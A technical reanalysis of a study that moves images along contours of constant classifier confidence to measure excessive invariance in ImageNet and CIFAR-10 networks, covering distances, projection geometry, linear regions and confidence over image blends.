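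They attribute these traces to the gradients of robust networks, which tend to line up with features people recognize. If a normal network's confidence in "terrier" depends on a pattern that looks like faint noise, a walk can keep that pattern without anyone noticing. But if a robust network relies more on shapes and textures that people also associate with terriers, what the walk must preserve is more likely to be visible.

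The traces are clearer with the robust DeiT-S. Its final images still look much more like the target than the source, but people can see the difference from the target. The LPIPS distance of 0.219 reflects this better than the pixel error does. A walk on the normal ResNet-50 that stops halfway, after 200 passes, has a slightly larger RMSE (0.052 compared with 0.046) but an LPIPS distance of only 0.064. The remaining difference in the robust DeiT-S images therefore changes AlexNet's activations over three times as much, despite the smaller pixel error. This fits the explanation in terms of recognizable features, although LPIPS can't show whether the features come from the source class.

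Robust networks are harder to fool than normal ones when judged by these distances. However, the ranking depends on the measure, since the robust ResNet-50 stays confident over a larger share of the space between images than the normal one.

### CIFAR-10

The normal WideResNet has an RMSE of 0.020, more than twice that of the normal ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Most of this gap probably comes from the number of passes, which was 300 for walks on CIFAR-10 and 400 for those on ImageNet. After 300 passes, the normal ResNet-50 had an RMSE of 0.019.

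After the same 300 passes, the robust networks ended five to six times as far from their targets as the normal one. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the high SSIM and low LPIPS values on CIFAR-10 that the final images look very similar to the targets. That is convincing for the normal network, but the measures conflict for the three robust ones. Their LPIPS distances are below 0.1, but SSIM is only about 0.7 and the pixel error is around 30 levels. An ImageNet walk on the normal ResNet-50 has a similar SSIM (0.715) after just 100 passes, at an RMSE of 0.141. LPIPS values for the small CIFAR-10 images may also not be comparable with those for ImageNet, because AlexNet was designed for much larger images. It is safer to say that the walks on the robust networks came fairly close to their targets than to call the results near-copies.

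The robust CIFAR-10 networks were also much less confident at the start, with average source confidences between 0.63 and 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the normal network. With a permitted loss of 0.25, a walk that starts at 0.63 can fall to 0.38, where another class could have the highest confidence. The distances don't show whether or how often this happened.

### More passes or longer steps

Balasubramanian and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time on 500 ImageNet images, using the normal ResNet-50. The table shows the effect of the number of passes and of η, the fraction of the remaining difference that each projected step is meant to cover.

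| η | Passes | RMSE | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.141 ± 0.029 | 0.288 ± 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.052 ± 0.010 | 0.064 ± 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.019 ± 0.004 | 0.011 ± 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.008 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.051 ± 0.011 | 0.063 ± 0.052 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0.019 ± 0.006 | 0.010 ± 0.019 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.008 ± 0.012 | 0.004 ± 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 0.257 ± 0.052 | 0.573 ± 0.089 |
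| 0.005 | 400 | 0.052 ± 0.010 | 0.065 ± 0.051 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.004 ± 0.013 | 0.003 ± 0.024 |

With η = 0.01, each additional hundred passes reduced the RMSE to about 40% of its previous value, close to the reduction expected from stepping straight towards the target without projection. The RMSE was still falling at 400 passes, so the value of 0.008 for the normal ResNet-50 mostly reflects when the walk ended, and a longer walk would probably have come closer.

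The average distance depends on the product of η and the number of passes. Doubling η to 0.02 and halving the passes to 100 gives an RMSE of 0.051, compared with 0.052 for 200 passes at 0.01. Halving η to 0.005 and doubling the passes to 400 also gives 0.052. At η = 0.001, even 400 passes were far too few, and the final images were 0.257 away from their targets.

A walk with longer steps (η = 0.04, 100 passes) has the same average RMSE as the default walk and takes a quarter of the computation. But the standard deviation rises from 0.001 to 0.012, which is larger than the mean. Since an RMSE can't be negative, a few walks must have ended much further away than the rest. For example, if 99 walks out of 100 ended at 0.007 and one ended at 0.12, the mean would be 0.008 and the standard deviation 0.011. In these few walks, the classifier's confidence probably fell far enough to trigger the stopping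 rule. Over the same distance, steps four times as long cause about four times as much drift, with only a quarter as many restoring steps to correct it.

The run with η = 0.05 and 400 passes shows the same pattern. It has the lowest average RMSE in the table, but its standard deviation is three times the mean. Its pixel error is half that of the default run, but its LPIPS distance is slightly worse (0.003 compared with 0.002). Long steps are a reasonable choice for a large batch where a few failures don't matter, but shorter steps are better when every walk needs to succeed.

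### The restoring step

The clearest result of these tests concerns ε, which sets the scale and limit of the restoring step. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran 400 passes at four values:

| ε | RMSE | LPIPS | SSIM | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.093 ± 0.063 | 0.147 ± 0.118 | 0.830 ± 0.129 | 0.234 ± 0.147 |
| 0.0002 | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.002 | 0.990 ± 0.025 | 0.040 ± 0.013 |
| 0.002 | 0.008 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.002 | 0.989 ± 0.025 | 0.045 ± 0.019 |
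| 0.02 | 0.008 ± 0.003 | 0.005 ± 0.015 | 0.986 ± 0.030 | 0.055 ± 0.055 |

Without a restoring step, the final images were on average more than ten times as far from their targets as with one. The problem disappeared at ε = 0.0002, the smallest non-zero value tested. That setting limits the restoring step to changing each colour value by at most 0.0002 per pass, a twentieth of one brightness level. The projected step is much longer for most of the walk. After 100 passes the remaining difference is about 0.141, and one percent of that is 0.0014, seven times the limit on the restoring step.

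This fits the circle example, where moving inward by a twentieth of the tangent step was enough to offset the drift. Such a small correction can work because it points in the direction in which confidence rises fastest.

The paper does not report how many passes each walk completed, but without the restoring step, many walks most likely lost more than 0.2 of confidence and stopped early. Their average RMSE of 0.093 is what a default walk reaches after about 140 of its 400 passes. The wide spread in RMSE also suggests early stopping. The standard deviation is 68% of the mean, compared with 21% for default walks that all end after 100 passes. Differences in the initial distance between source and target images can't account for so much variation, but walks stopping at different points can. Some walks may also have reached a point where the projection left them almost no way forward, which would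 produce a similar spread.

Even so, the projection alone covered most of the distance to the target. Walks with η = 0.001 ended at an average distance of 0.257 from the target, so the source and target images must have been at least that far apart on average at the start. Walks without a restoring step ended at 0.093, so they covered at least 64% of the distance on average.

Raising ε from zero to 0.0002 brought the final images closer to their targets, but raising it further to 0.02 slightly increased the ℓ∞ and LPIPS distances. Balasubramanian and colleagues write that a larger ε brings the images closer, which their figures support only for the first of these changes. This may be because a restoring step that is large relative to the last, very short projected steps can push the image away from its target again. In walks of only 100 passes, raising ε from 0.002 to 0.012 left the RMSE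 at 0.141. The benefit they report from a larger ε in short walks is higher confidence in the area between the images.

### Distances in place of human labels

Balasubramanian and colleagues judged the final images by the four distances and their own inspection of examples. They did not ask people to label the images, although excessive invariance is defined by people's labels. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier compared a network's answers with people's labels on handwritten digits they had altered. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% but agreed with people only 60% of the time.

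The lack of human labels hardly matters for the normal networks, because an image that differs from a terrier photograph by two or three brightness levels is still a picture of a terrier. It matters more for the robust DeiT-S and most for the robust CIFAR-10 networks, because people might see a mixture of two classes in those images or be unsure what they show. The result would also be most interesting for the robust networks, since their training was meant to bring them closer to human judgement.

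Methods other than LST can also reach a small final distance. For example, a targeted adversarial attack can start from the terrier photograph and change it slightly until the normal ResNet-50 is highly confident that it shows a goose. The walk adds a route from the real goose along which confidence stays high, but the distances don't measure the quality of that route.

The choice of images also limits the results. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target class, and 5,000 walks can cover at most 0.5% of them. Random sampling makes the averages trustworthy, but it could easily miss rare pairs for which the walk fails. The paper gives neither the worst distance nor the share of walks that came within a fixed distance of the target, so its claim that the method works for arbitrary pairs is supported only for typical ones. The CIFAR-10 targets were even less varied.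 Each class had one fixed target image, so the 9,000 walks on each network had at most ten different targets.

The source images were probably not a random sample of ImageNet. The normal ResNet-50 gave them an average confidence of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random sample would include misclassified photographs with near-zero confidence for the correct label, so the standard deviation would be much larger. The results therefore seem to apply to photographs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. Walks that start from photographs it classifies less confidently might lose the source class sooner.

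### Replications and newer models

Balasubramanian and colleagues presented their results in 2023 at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Every network they tested assigns each input to one of a fixed list of 10 or 1,000 classes.

Sadasivan's 2025 thesis includes the original paper's ImageNet table unchanged. It is not an independent replication, since Sadasivan co-wrote that paper and, according to the thesis, ran its tests of the different settings himself. A brief search found no replication by another group and no LST results for vision models from 2025 or 2026. Such work may exist, but for now the distances rest on one group's experiments, and it is an open question whether a walk would get as close on newer models.

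## Why the projection costs so little in high dimensions

LST's projection removes part of every step, but the images approach the target almost as fast as they would without it. The projection still has a large effect on confidence. Without it and the stopping rule, the loop would fade the goose photograph into the terrier photograph, where the confidence for "goose" is 0.

Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute LST's success partly to the d − 1 dimensions that remain after the projection. This can't be the whole reason, because a step can lie entirely in the one dimension that the projection removes. How much of a step the projection removes depends on the angle between the step and the gradient.

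### Random directions and the gradient

Let θ be the angle between the gradient and the difference Δx from the current image to the target. The projection removes a component of length |cos θ| ‖Δx‖ and leaves a component of length sin θ ‖Δx‖.

If the target lay in a random direction, the average of cos² θ would be 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In coordinates whose first axis points along the gradient, cos θ is the first coordinate of u, the vector of length 1 pointing toward the target. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d.

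In three dimensions, the projection would remove a third of the step's squared length on average. On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, a typical cosine is √(1/3,072) = 0.018. On ImageNet, with d = 150,528, it is 0.0026, which corresponds to an angle of 89.85 degrees, and the projection shortens the step by only about three parts in a million.

Large exceptions are rare. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) bounds how often they occur. For ImageNet inputs, the bound implies that at most one random direction in a million has a cosine above 0.0155.

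The same geometry explains why classifiers tolerate random noise much better than adversarial perturbations. For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer points along the gradient. Only about 1/√d of the length of a random perturbation lies in that direction, so random noise has to be about √d times as long to change the answer, or 388 times for ImageNet. If an attacker can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on two convolutional ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with 1,000 random images each. For subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions, the formula predicts a factor of 10, and the measured averages were only 4% higher.

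That experiment used random directions, which have no connection to the network. Two photographs, by contrast, differ largely in broad patterns of light and colour, so the effective number of dimensions may be far below 150,528. Even with 1,000 effective dimensions, though, a typical cosine would be 0.03, and the projection would still remove little of the difference between the photographs. A more serious objection is that training the network to tell photographs apart also shapes its gradient. A network that separates geese from terriers must respond to something in the difference between them, so its gradient could point along that difference much more than a random vector would.

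### A check against the published distances

The speed of the walk gives an indirect test. Leave out the restoring step for the moment. One pass multiplies the part of Δx orthogonal to the gradient by 1 − η and leaves the part along the gradient as it was, so

‖Δx_new‖² = ‖Δx‖² [ (1 − η)² sin² θ + cos² θ ].

If the cosine is close to zero, the distance is multiplied by 1 − η on each pass, just as it would be without the projection. With η = 0.01, a hundred passes should reduce it to 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6% of its starting value. The published RMSE after 100 passes was 0.141, which implies a starting RMSE of 0.141/0.366 = 0.385. From that starting value, we can predict the RMSE for every other run in which Balasubramanian and colleagues varied η or the number of passes.

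| η | Passes | Predicted RMSE | Published RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 0.258 | 0.257 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The predictions come from arithmetic on published averages for the normal ResNet-50. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not run this check or report the angles.

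The agreement rules out large cosines over most of the walk. A cosine of 0.3 on every pass would have left an RMSE of 0.023 after 300 passes. But the check isn't precise enough to confirm 0.0026, because a constant cosine of 0.1 would give the same rounded figures after 200, 300 and 400 passes. So this network's gradient could be nearly 40 times as well aligned with the direction to the target as a random vector without slowing the walk much.

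The rule no longer holds in the last row. After 400 passes with η = 0.05, a walk that lost no progress to the projection would be about a billionth of the starting distance from its target, but the published average is 0.004. Some of the gap comes from a few walks that ended early, and some may come from the restoring step, so a typical walk may come closer than 0.004.

The gradient cannot stay nearly orthogonal to the target direction all the way to the target. The confidence for "goose" has to fall from almost 1 to 0 over the short distance between the final image and the terrier photograph, so somewhere on the line between them the gradient must have a substantial component along that line.

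The adversarially trained networks stop following the rule much earlier. From the same starting distance, 400 passes at η = 0.01 should bring any network to about 0.007, but the robust ResNet-50 ended at 0.029 and the robust DeiT-S at 0.046. Slower progress alone would explain the robust ResNet-50's result only if its cosine were about 0.6 on every pass, over 200 times the value for a random direction. More likely, part of the difference lies along the gradient and never shrinks. A linear classifier shows how this happens.

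### Where the walk ends for a linear classifier

Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score s(x) = w · x + b and converts it to a confidence with a strictly increasing function. Its confidence contours are flat and parallel, and its gradient points along w everywhere. A projected step is orthogonal to w, so it leaves the score exactly unchanged and needs no restoring step.

Split the initial difference between target and source into a part along w and a part p₀ orthogonal to it:

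x_t − x_s = c w + p₀, where c = (s(x_t) − s(x_s)) / ‖w‖².

Every pass multiplies the orthogonal part by 1 − η and leaves c w alone. After k passes, the remaining difference is

x_t − x_k = c w + (1 − η)ᵏ p₀.

The second term tends to zero, so the walk approaches the point x_t − c w. This is the projection of the target onto the source's contour, and its distance from the target is

‖c w‖ = |s(x_t) − s(x_s)| / ‖w‖,

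the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the gradient. In the earlier example with a difference of (3, 4) and a gradient of (0, 2), the score gap is 8, so the walk ends at a distance of 8/2 = 4 from its target.

This endpoint of the long walk from the source is also the closest image to the target that has the source's score. Any perturbation r that gives the target this score must satisfy w · r = s(x_s) − s(x_t). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w · r| is at most ‖w‖ ‖r‖, so r can't be shorter than the score gap divided by ‖w‖. Only a perturbation parallel to w achieves this minimum, and that perturbation is −c w, which takes the target to the endpoint.

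A walk on a linear classifier ends near its target exactly when the target has a nearby adversarial example with the source's score. Fawzi and colleagues use the same formula for the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the score is zero. If the source and target lie on opposite sides of the boundary, the final distance is the sum of their distances to it, because the target's adversarial example must be as far inside the source class as the source image is.

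The near-orthogonality argument and this result both concern the length of the part of the initial difference that lies along w. This length is |cos θ| ‖x_t − x_s‖, where θ is the angle between w and the difference at the start of the walk. For a linear classifier, it is also the final distance. With a random gradient, |cos θ| would be about 0.0026, so a starting RMSE of 0.385 would shrink to 0.385 × 0.0026 = 0.001.

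Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that, for a linear classifier with b = 0, the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. A classifier whose gradient is almost orthogonal to every image must therefore have adversarial examples close to every image.

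Even if the projection removes only a tiny fraction of the step, the removed component may be large enough to change the classifier's answer. Two CIFAR-10 images with an RMSE of 0.4 between them are 0.4 × √3,072 = 22 apart in Euclidean distance. The component along a random direction is about 0.018 of that length, or 0.4. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that the smallest perturbations found to change a normally trained CIFAR-10 network's answer had an average length of 0.21. The removed component, about 2% of the step, would therefore be about twice as long as a perturbation that can change the answer when it points in the right direction.

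The linear case also shows how much of the source survives an unfinished walk. Write q for (1 − η)ᵏ. The image after k passes is

x_k = (1 − q) x_t + q x_s − (1 − q) c w.

After 400 passes with η = 0.01, q is 0.018. The image is then a blend of 98.2% target and 1.8% source, with a multiple of the gradient subtracted. As q shrinks, the source disappears from the blend and affects the endpoint only through its score, so two goose photographs with equal scores would lead to the same final picture for a given target. The more visible traces of the source in images from the robust DeiT-S can't come from the blend alone, because 1.8% of a photograph is less than five brightness levels. These traces suggest that the curvature of that network's contours matters.

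### Why robust networks end further away

In the linear formula, adversarial training raises the ratio of the score gap to the gradient's length, which raises the final distance of a walk by the same factor. The gradient's length alone isn't a useful measure, because multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies the gradient by ten without moving the images or the contours.

The formula also gives a rough lower limit on the final distance for robust networks. If every colour value may change by at most ε, the most damaging change to a linear classifier moves each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its partial derivative. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. If all d partial derivatives have the same size a, that sum is d a, while the Euclidean length of the gradient is √d a. A classifier that withstands every such change to the target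 has a score gap larger than ε d a, so the final distance is more than ε √d and the RMSE is above ε.

For the ImageNet networks, ε is 4/255, or 0.016. The robust ResNet-50's RMSE of 0.029 is almost twice this limit, whereas the normal one's 0.008 is below it. The limit would be lower with an uneven gradient. The calculation indicates the scale but isn't a proof, because the actual differences are uneven. In a typical final image, at least one colour value is off by about three quarters of the full range.

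Subtracting the unfinished part of the walk also lets us convert the final distances into cosines. Suppose the starting RMSE was again 0.385 and the unfinished part 0.007. For the robust ResNet-50, Pythagoras leaves √(0.029² − 0.007²) = 0.028 along the gradient, which gives an initial cosine of 0.07. For the robust DeiT-S the cosine is 0.12. These cosines are 28 and 46 times the typical value for a random direction, but the angles are still 86 and 83 degrees. Even for a robust network, then, the distance lost to the projection is small compared with the whole distance between two photographs.

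Two other studies support the idea that gradients become less random as networks become more robust. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on the input gradient, which makes networks more robust. They then measured the length of each image's component along the gradient. Across the resulting networks, the median length rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. Within a single ImageNet model, however, they saw no correlation between the two quantities across images.

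*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared input gradients with an estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the two grew more similar as robustness increased. According to the study, people find the gradients meaningful when a model is moderately robust, but not when it is weakly or excessively robust.

On CIFAR-10, the linear account predicts the right order but not the right size. In the 2019 attack paper, the smallest perturbations found had an average length of 0.21 for a normal network and 0.73 and 0.70 for two adversarially trained ones, about 3.5 times as long. The LST distances for robust CIFAR-10 networks, converted to Euclidean length, are between 6.0 and 7.0. The two papers tested different networks, but that alone doesn't explain a gap this large.

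Much of it may come from the difference between the two tasks. The attack paper's figures measure how far an image is from any wrong answer, while a walk must reach one particular class and come within 0.25 of the source's confidence. The walk is also unfinished after 300 passes, although this accounts for only about 1 of the 6 or 7 units if the starting RMSE was around 0.4. Some walks may have stopped early or become stuck. We can't tell from the linear formula how much each of these contributed.

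### What changes when the contours curve

One half of the link between endpoints and adversarial examples doesn't depend on linearity. If a walk ends at a distance r from a correctly classified target, the network still predicts the source class there, and r is small enough that people don't see the difference, then the endpoint is an adversarial example for that target. This holds for any classifier and any contour.

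*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the problem of finding the smallest successful perturbation has no closed-form solution for such networks. Iterative attacks, like a finished walk, therefore give only an upper bound on the true minimum.

The converse depends on the shape of the contour. The point on a contour closest to the target minimizes ½‖x_t − x‖² subject to f(x) = p. At a smooth point of the contour, Lagrange multipliers require x_t − x to be parallel to ∇f(x). A projected walk without restoring steps stops under the same condition. Only one point on a flat contour meets this condition, but several points on a curved contour can, so a walk may get stuck far from its target. A nearby adversarial example may also lie in a separate part of the high-confidence region that no high-confidence path from the source can reach.

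The linear formula nevertheless works well over the short distances of adversarial examples. Etmann and colleagues used it to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary, taking the smallest ratio of score difference to gradient difference over all rival classes. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 validation images. On ImageNet, the estimates were highly correlated with the distances the attack found, although the networks were not linear all the way to the boundary. The formula is therefore useful for the last stretch of a walk, near the target, but of little use for the long stretch before that.

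The linear picture also fails over the whole path. Balasubramanian and colleagues drew a straight line from the source image through the final image and continued it past that point. Confidence fell rapidly even for very small extensions, a property they call "extremality". In a linear classifier, confidence would stay constant however far the line was extended, because the whole line would lie in the contour.

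The rapid fall is less surprising given the scale of the images. With a starting RMSE of 0.385, extending the line by 2% moves the image by about 0.008, as much as the remaining distance to the target. The extended line therefore passes very close to a photograph that the network confidently classifies as a terrier, and the contour must bend somewhere in that small gap. Recording the angle between the gradient and the remaining difference during the last passes would directly test whether the final distance is a component that the walk can't remove while staying on the contour. If it is, the two vectors should become nearly parallel. Each pass already computes both, so the measurement would add almost no computation.

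### Counting the regions of a ReLU network

Balasubramanian and colleagues propose another reason long paths might preserve confidence, based on the linear regions of ReLU networks. Inside one region, the gradient of an output neuron is constant, so d − 1 independent directions leave the output unchanged. A second region usually has a different gradient. A direction that leaves the output unchanged in both regions must be orthogonal to both gradients, so at least d − 2 independent directions remain.

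If a straight path crosses n regions, any direction v they share must satisfy n linear equations of the form g_i · v = 0. The solutions span at least d − n dimensions, which guarantees a shared direction only if n is smaller than d. In three dimensions, for example, two regions with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) share the direction (0, 0, 1), but adding a third region with gradient (0, 0, 1) leaves no shared direction.

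*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) describes how to compute n exactly by going through the network layer by layer. Along a straight line, the input to a ReLU is an affine function of position until some earlier ReLU switches on or off. On each such stretch, the input can cross zero only once, so the ReLU adds at most one new border. If every neuron split every existing stretch, the number of regions would double with each neuron.

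Typical networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that for randomly initialized networks, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons. They also trained small fully connected networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and counted regions along lines from the origin through training images. The count began very close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) repeated the measurement on three network sizes, with ten training runs each, and got very similar results.

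The guarantee is useful for these small networks. A network with three layers of 64 neurons has 192 neurons, so a line crosses roughly 192 regions. MNIST images have 784 pixel values, which leaves about 592 shared directions.

ResNet-50, by contrast, has 9,006,592 ReLUs, according to *CrypTFlow2* (2020), a paper on running neural networks on encrypted data. That is 60 times the number of input dimensions. If a line crossed as many regions as there are ReLUs, d − n would be about minus 8.9 million, so nothing would be guaranteed.

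This estimate applies Hanin and Rolnick's result beyond the cases they studied. Their proof covers networks at initialization, their measurements cover only small fully connected networks, and the segment between two photographs is shorter than the lines they used. But n would have to be much smaller for the guarantee to hold. It fails if just 1.7% of the ReLUs each switch once, at separate points along the path. Any ReLU that is on for the goose and off for the terrier must switch somewhere between them, and two unrelated photographs probably differ in far more than 1.7% of the ReLUs. Anyone with the network could check this by running it once on each image and comparing the ReLU states.

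A ReLU can switch on or off without changing the gradient. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) distinguishes activation regions, in which every ReLU keeps its state, from linear regions, in which the network computes one linear function. If a whole layer is off, for example, many activation regions merge into one linear region. According to the paper, the numbers of activation and linear regions are usually very similar, so such merging is unlikely to remove the factor of 60.

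Shared directions may exist even when the region count can't guarantee them. The count treats every region's gradient as a new independent direction, but neighbouring regions may have almost identical gradients. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) measured the density of regions in convolutional networks along paths between altered versions of CIFAR images, and found settings in which this density was an unreliable measure of how nonlinear the network was. The network's function can bend only slightly over thousands of region crossings or sharply over a few. Whether shared directions exist depends on how many clearly different directions the gradients span, and n is only an upper limit on that number.

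Even a large shared space would stop the path far from the target only if the direction to the target lay close to that space. Suppose the gradients along a path span m independent directions that are random relative to the target. By the same symmetry as before, removing these directions takes away m/d of the squared length of the vector to the target on average, so the path ends at √(m/d) of its starting distance from the target. With m = 1,000 on ImageNet, this fraction is 8%, for an RMSE of 0.03. The RMSE of 0.004 that remained after 400 passes with η = 0.05 corresponds to m = 16.

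Each pass of LST has to be orthogonal only to the current gradient, so LST doesn't need directions that every region shares. If the next gradient differs, the walk can move along the component that the projection removed before. A change of gradient can therefore help a walk reach its target, whereas the region count includes it only as a restriction.

The argument also concerns a single output neuron. Softmax confidence depends on all the logits, and its gradient can change direction inside a linear region as the weights of the competing classes in that gradient change. DeiT-S isn't a ReLU network and has no such regions, yet its normal version came almost as close to its targets as the normal ResNet-50. The region count may describe one way high-confidence paths arise, but it can't be the general reason for them.

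### How much room the stopping rule leaves

LST also has more room to move than the dimension count for an exact contour suggests, because it can lose up to 0.2 in confidence and never has to stay on one contour. When the source confidence is high, softmax turns this allowance into a thick layer of permitted inputs.

The thickness is easiest to see in the log-odds of the source class, log(f/(1 − f)). For the normal ResNet-50, a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.79 lowers the log-odds from 4.6 to 1.3, a loss of 3.3. For the normal DeiT-S, whose average starting confidence is 0.85, the same tolerance of 0.2 allows a loss of only 1.1. The normal ResNet-50 therefore has about three times as much room in log-odds, because the softmax function is flat near its top.

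In a two-class linear classifier, the tolerance can be converted into distance. If the log-odds are 4.6 at the source and −4.6 at the target, a walk that stays exactly on the source's contour ends 9.2/‖w‖ from the target. A path that used the full tolerance could end where the log-odds are 1.3, at a distance of 5.9/‖w‖, which is 36% closer.

LST doesn't use this opportunity. It projects every step, and the restoring step pushes confidence back up. A simple addition would be to end the walk by stepping straight towards the target until confidence reaches the limit. Currently, the tolerance is mainly a safety margin against the drift that straight steps cause.

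The evidence is mixed on whether thickness determines how close a walk comes. If it did, networks with more confident answers should come closer. The normal ResNet-50, with an average source confidence of 0.99, does come closest. But the normal DeiT-S starts at 0.85 and reaches an RMSE of 0.011, while the robust ResNet-50 starts slightly higher, at 0.88, and ends at 0.029. The tolerance allows these two networks nearly the same range of log-odds, so how they were trained seems to matter more. The effect of saturation can't be measured separately, because there are only four ImageNet networks and no published runs with a different tolerance.

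### The same dimension with different classifiers

When d is large, a direction unrelated to the gradient is likely to be nearly orthogonal to it, but the difference between two images may still be related to the gradient. For example, a linear classifier with the same 150,528 inputs as ResNet-50, and therefore the same 150,527-dimensional contours, could have a gradient that points exactly from one goose photograph to one terrier photograph. A walk between these two photographs wouldn't move at all, because the projection would remove the whole difference.

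A walk can also go a long way when the classifier is perfect. In the earlier example of spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, a classifier that correctly measures distance from the centre using all 500 coordinates has spherical contours. Two random points, one on each sphere, are about √(1² + 1.3²) = 1.64 apart, because their directions from the centre are nearly orthogonal. A walk from the inner point can follow its sphere until it is directly between the centre and the target, 0.3 from the target. This reduces the distance to the target by 82% at constant confidence, and the point is still classified correctly.

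High dimension makes such a walk possible, but the classifier determines how much distance remains at the end. On the two spheres, the remaining 0.3 is the true gap between the classes. In the goose and terrier case, people would have changed their label long before the walk ended, and the small remaining distance comes from the network's sensitivity to tiny changes near the terrier photograph.

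## How far high confidence extends between images

The distance remaining at the end of a walk describes only the neighbourhood of the target. Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured how much of the space between images a network assigns to the source class. They drew a straight line from each source image to the endpoint, the final image of a walk. Each point on this line is a blend of the two images, and at the midpoint every colour value is their average. They also took two endpoints from the same source and measured confidence over the triangle that the three images span. At the centre of the triangle, each image contributes a third of the blend.

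On ImageNet, each source image has five endpoints, and each of the ten pairs of endpoints forms a triangle with the source. Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled 66 equally spaced points in each triangle, the number in a triangular grid with 11 points per side. On CIFAR-10, nine endpoints per source give 36 triangles, with about 65 points in each. The table shows average confidence for the source class.

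| Dataset and network | Source image | Line | Triangle | Triangle without the two lines (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, normal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
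| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. In a grid of 66 points, 21 lie on the two lines from the source to the endpoints. Subtracting those 21 points, each counted at the average line confidence, from the grid's total confidence and dividing by 45 gives the average for the other points.

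The normal ResNet-50 is almost as confident on the lines as at the source image, but much less confident in the rest of the triangle. Few points have intermediate confidence. At 51% of the sampled points, confidence is at most 0.1 below that of the source image, and allowing a drop of 0.3 adds only another 3% of the points. The robust ResNet-50 stays confident over most of the triangle.

For five of the eight networks, average confidence is higher on the line than at the source. For these networks, a goose photograph with part of another picture blended in tends to get higher confidence for "goose" than the original photograph. The restoring step probably causes this, since it can raise confidence above its starting value.

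### How much confidence would be justified

Some of the high confidence on these lines is correct, because a blend close to the source still looks like a goose. If people labelled each blend by the picture that contributes most to it, a classifier that matched their labels with full confidence would average 0.5 on the line and one third over the triangle. The normal ResNet-50 exceeds these values by 0.46 and 0.23, and the robust one by 0.43 and 0.50. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead compare against 0.001, the confidence of a random classifier with 1,000 classes, which makes the excess look larger than it is. But one half and one third are also rough guides, since nobody asked people to label the blends, and many may look like double exposures with no clear label.

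A high average also doesn't guarantee high confidence at every point. A line with ten sampled points at 0.99 and one at 0.66 still averages 0.96. The paper's colour maps show no such dips on the goose's walks to four other classes, but the paper doesn't report the lowest confidence on each line for the full set.

### Why confidence in the triangle falls as the endpoints approach their targets

In tests on 500 images with the normal ResNet-50, triangle confidence fell from 0.91 after 100 passes to 0.56 after 400. Most of this fall has a simple geometrical explanation, although the high-confidence region seems smaller when the walk gets closer to its targets.

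As in the linear case, an endpoint is roughly a blend of target and source, with a source share of (1 − η)ᵐ after m passes. After 100 passes with η = 0.01, that share is 37%, so even the side of the triangle furthest from the source is 37% goose. At the middle of that side, the terrier and the meerkat contribute 32% each. After 400 passes, the goose's share along that side is 2%. The fourth column below, calculated from this rule, gives the share of the triangle's area where the source contributes more than either target.

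| η | Passes | Line confidence | Area where the source contributes most | Triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 400 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.999 | 82% | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.996 | 44% | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.985 | 37% | 0.61 |
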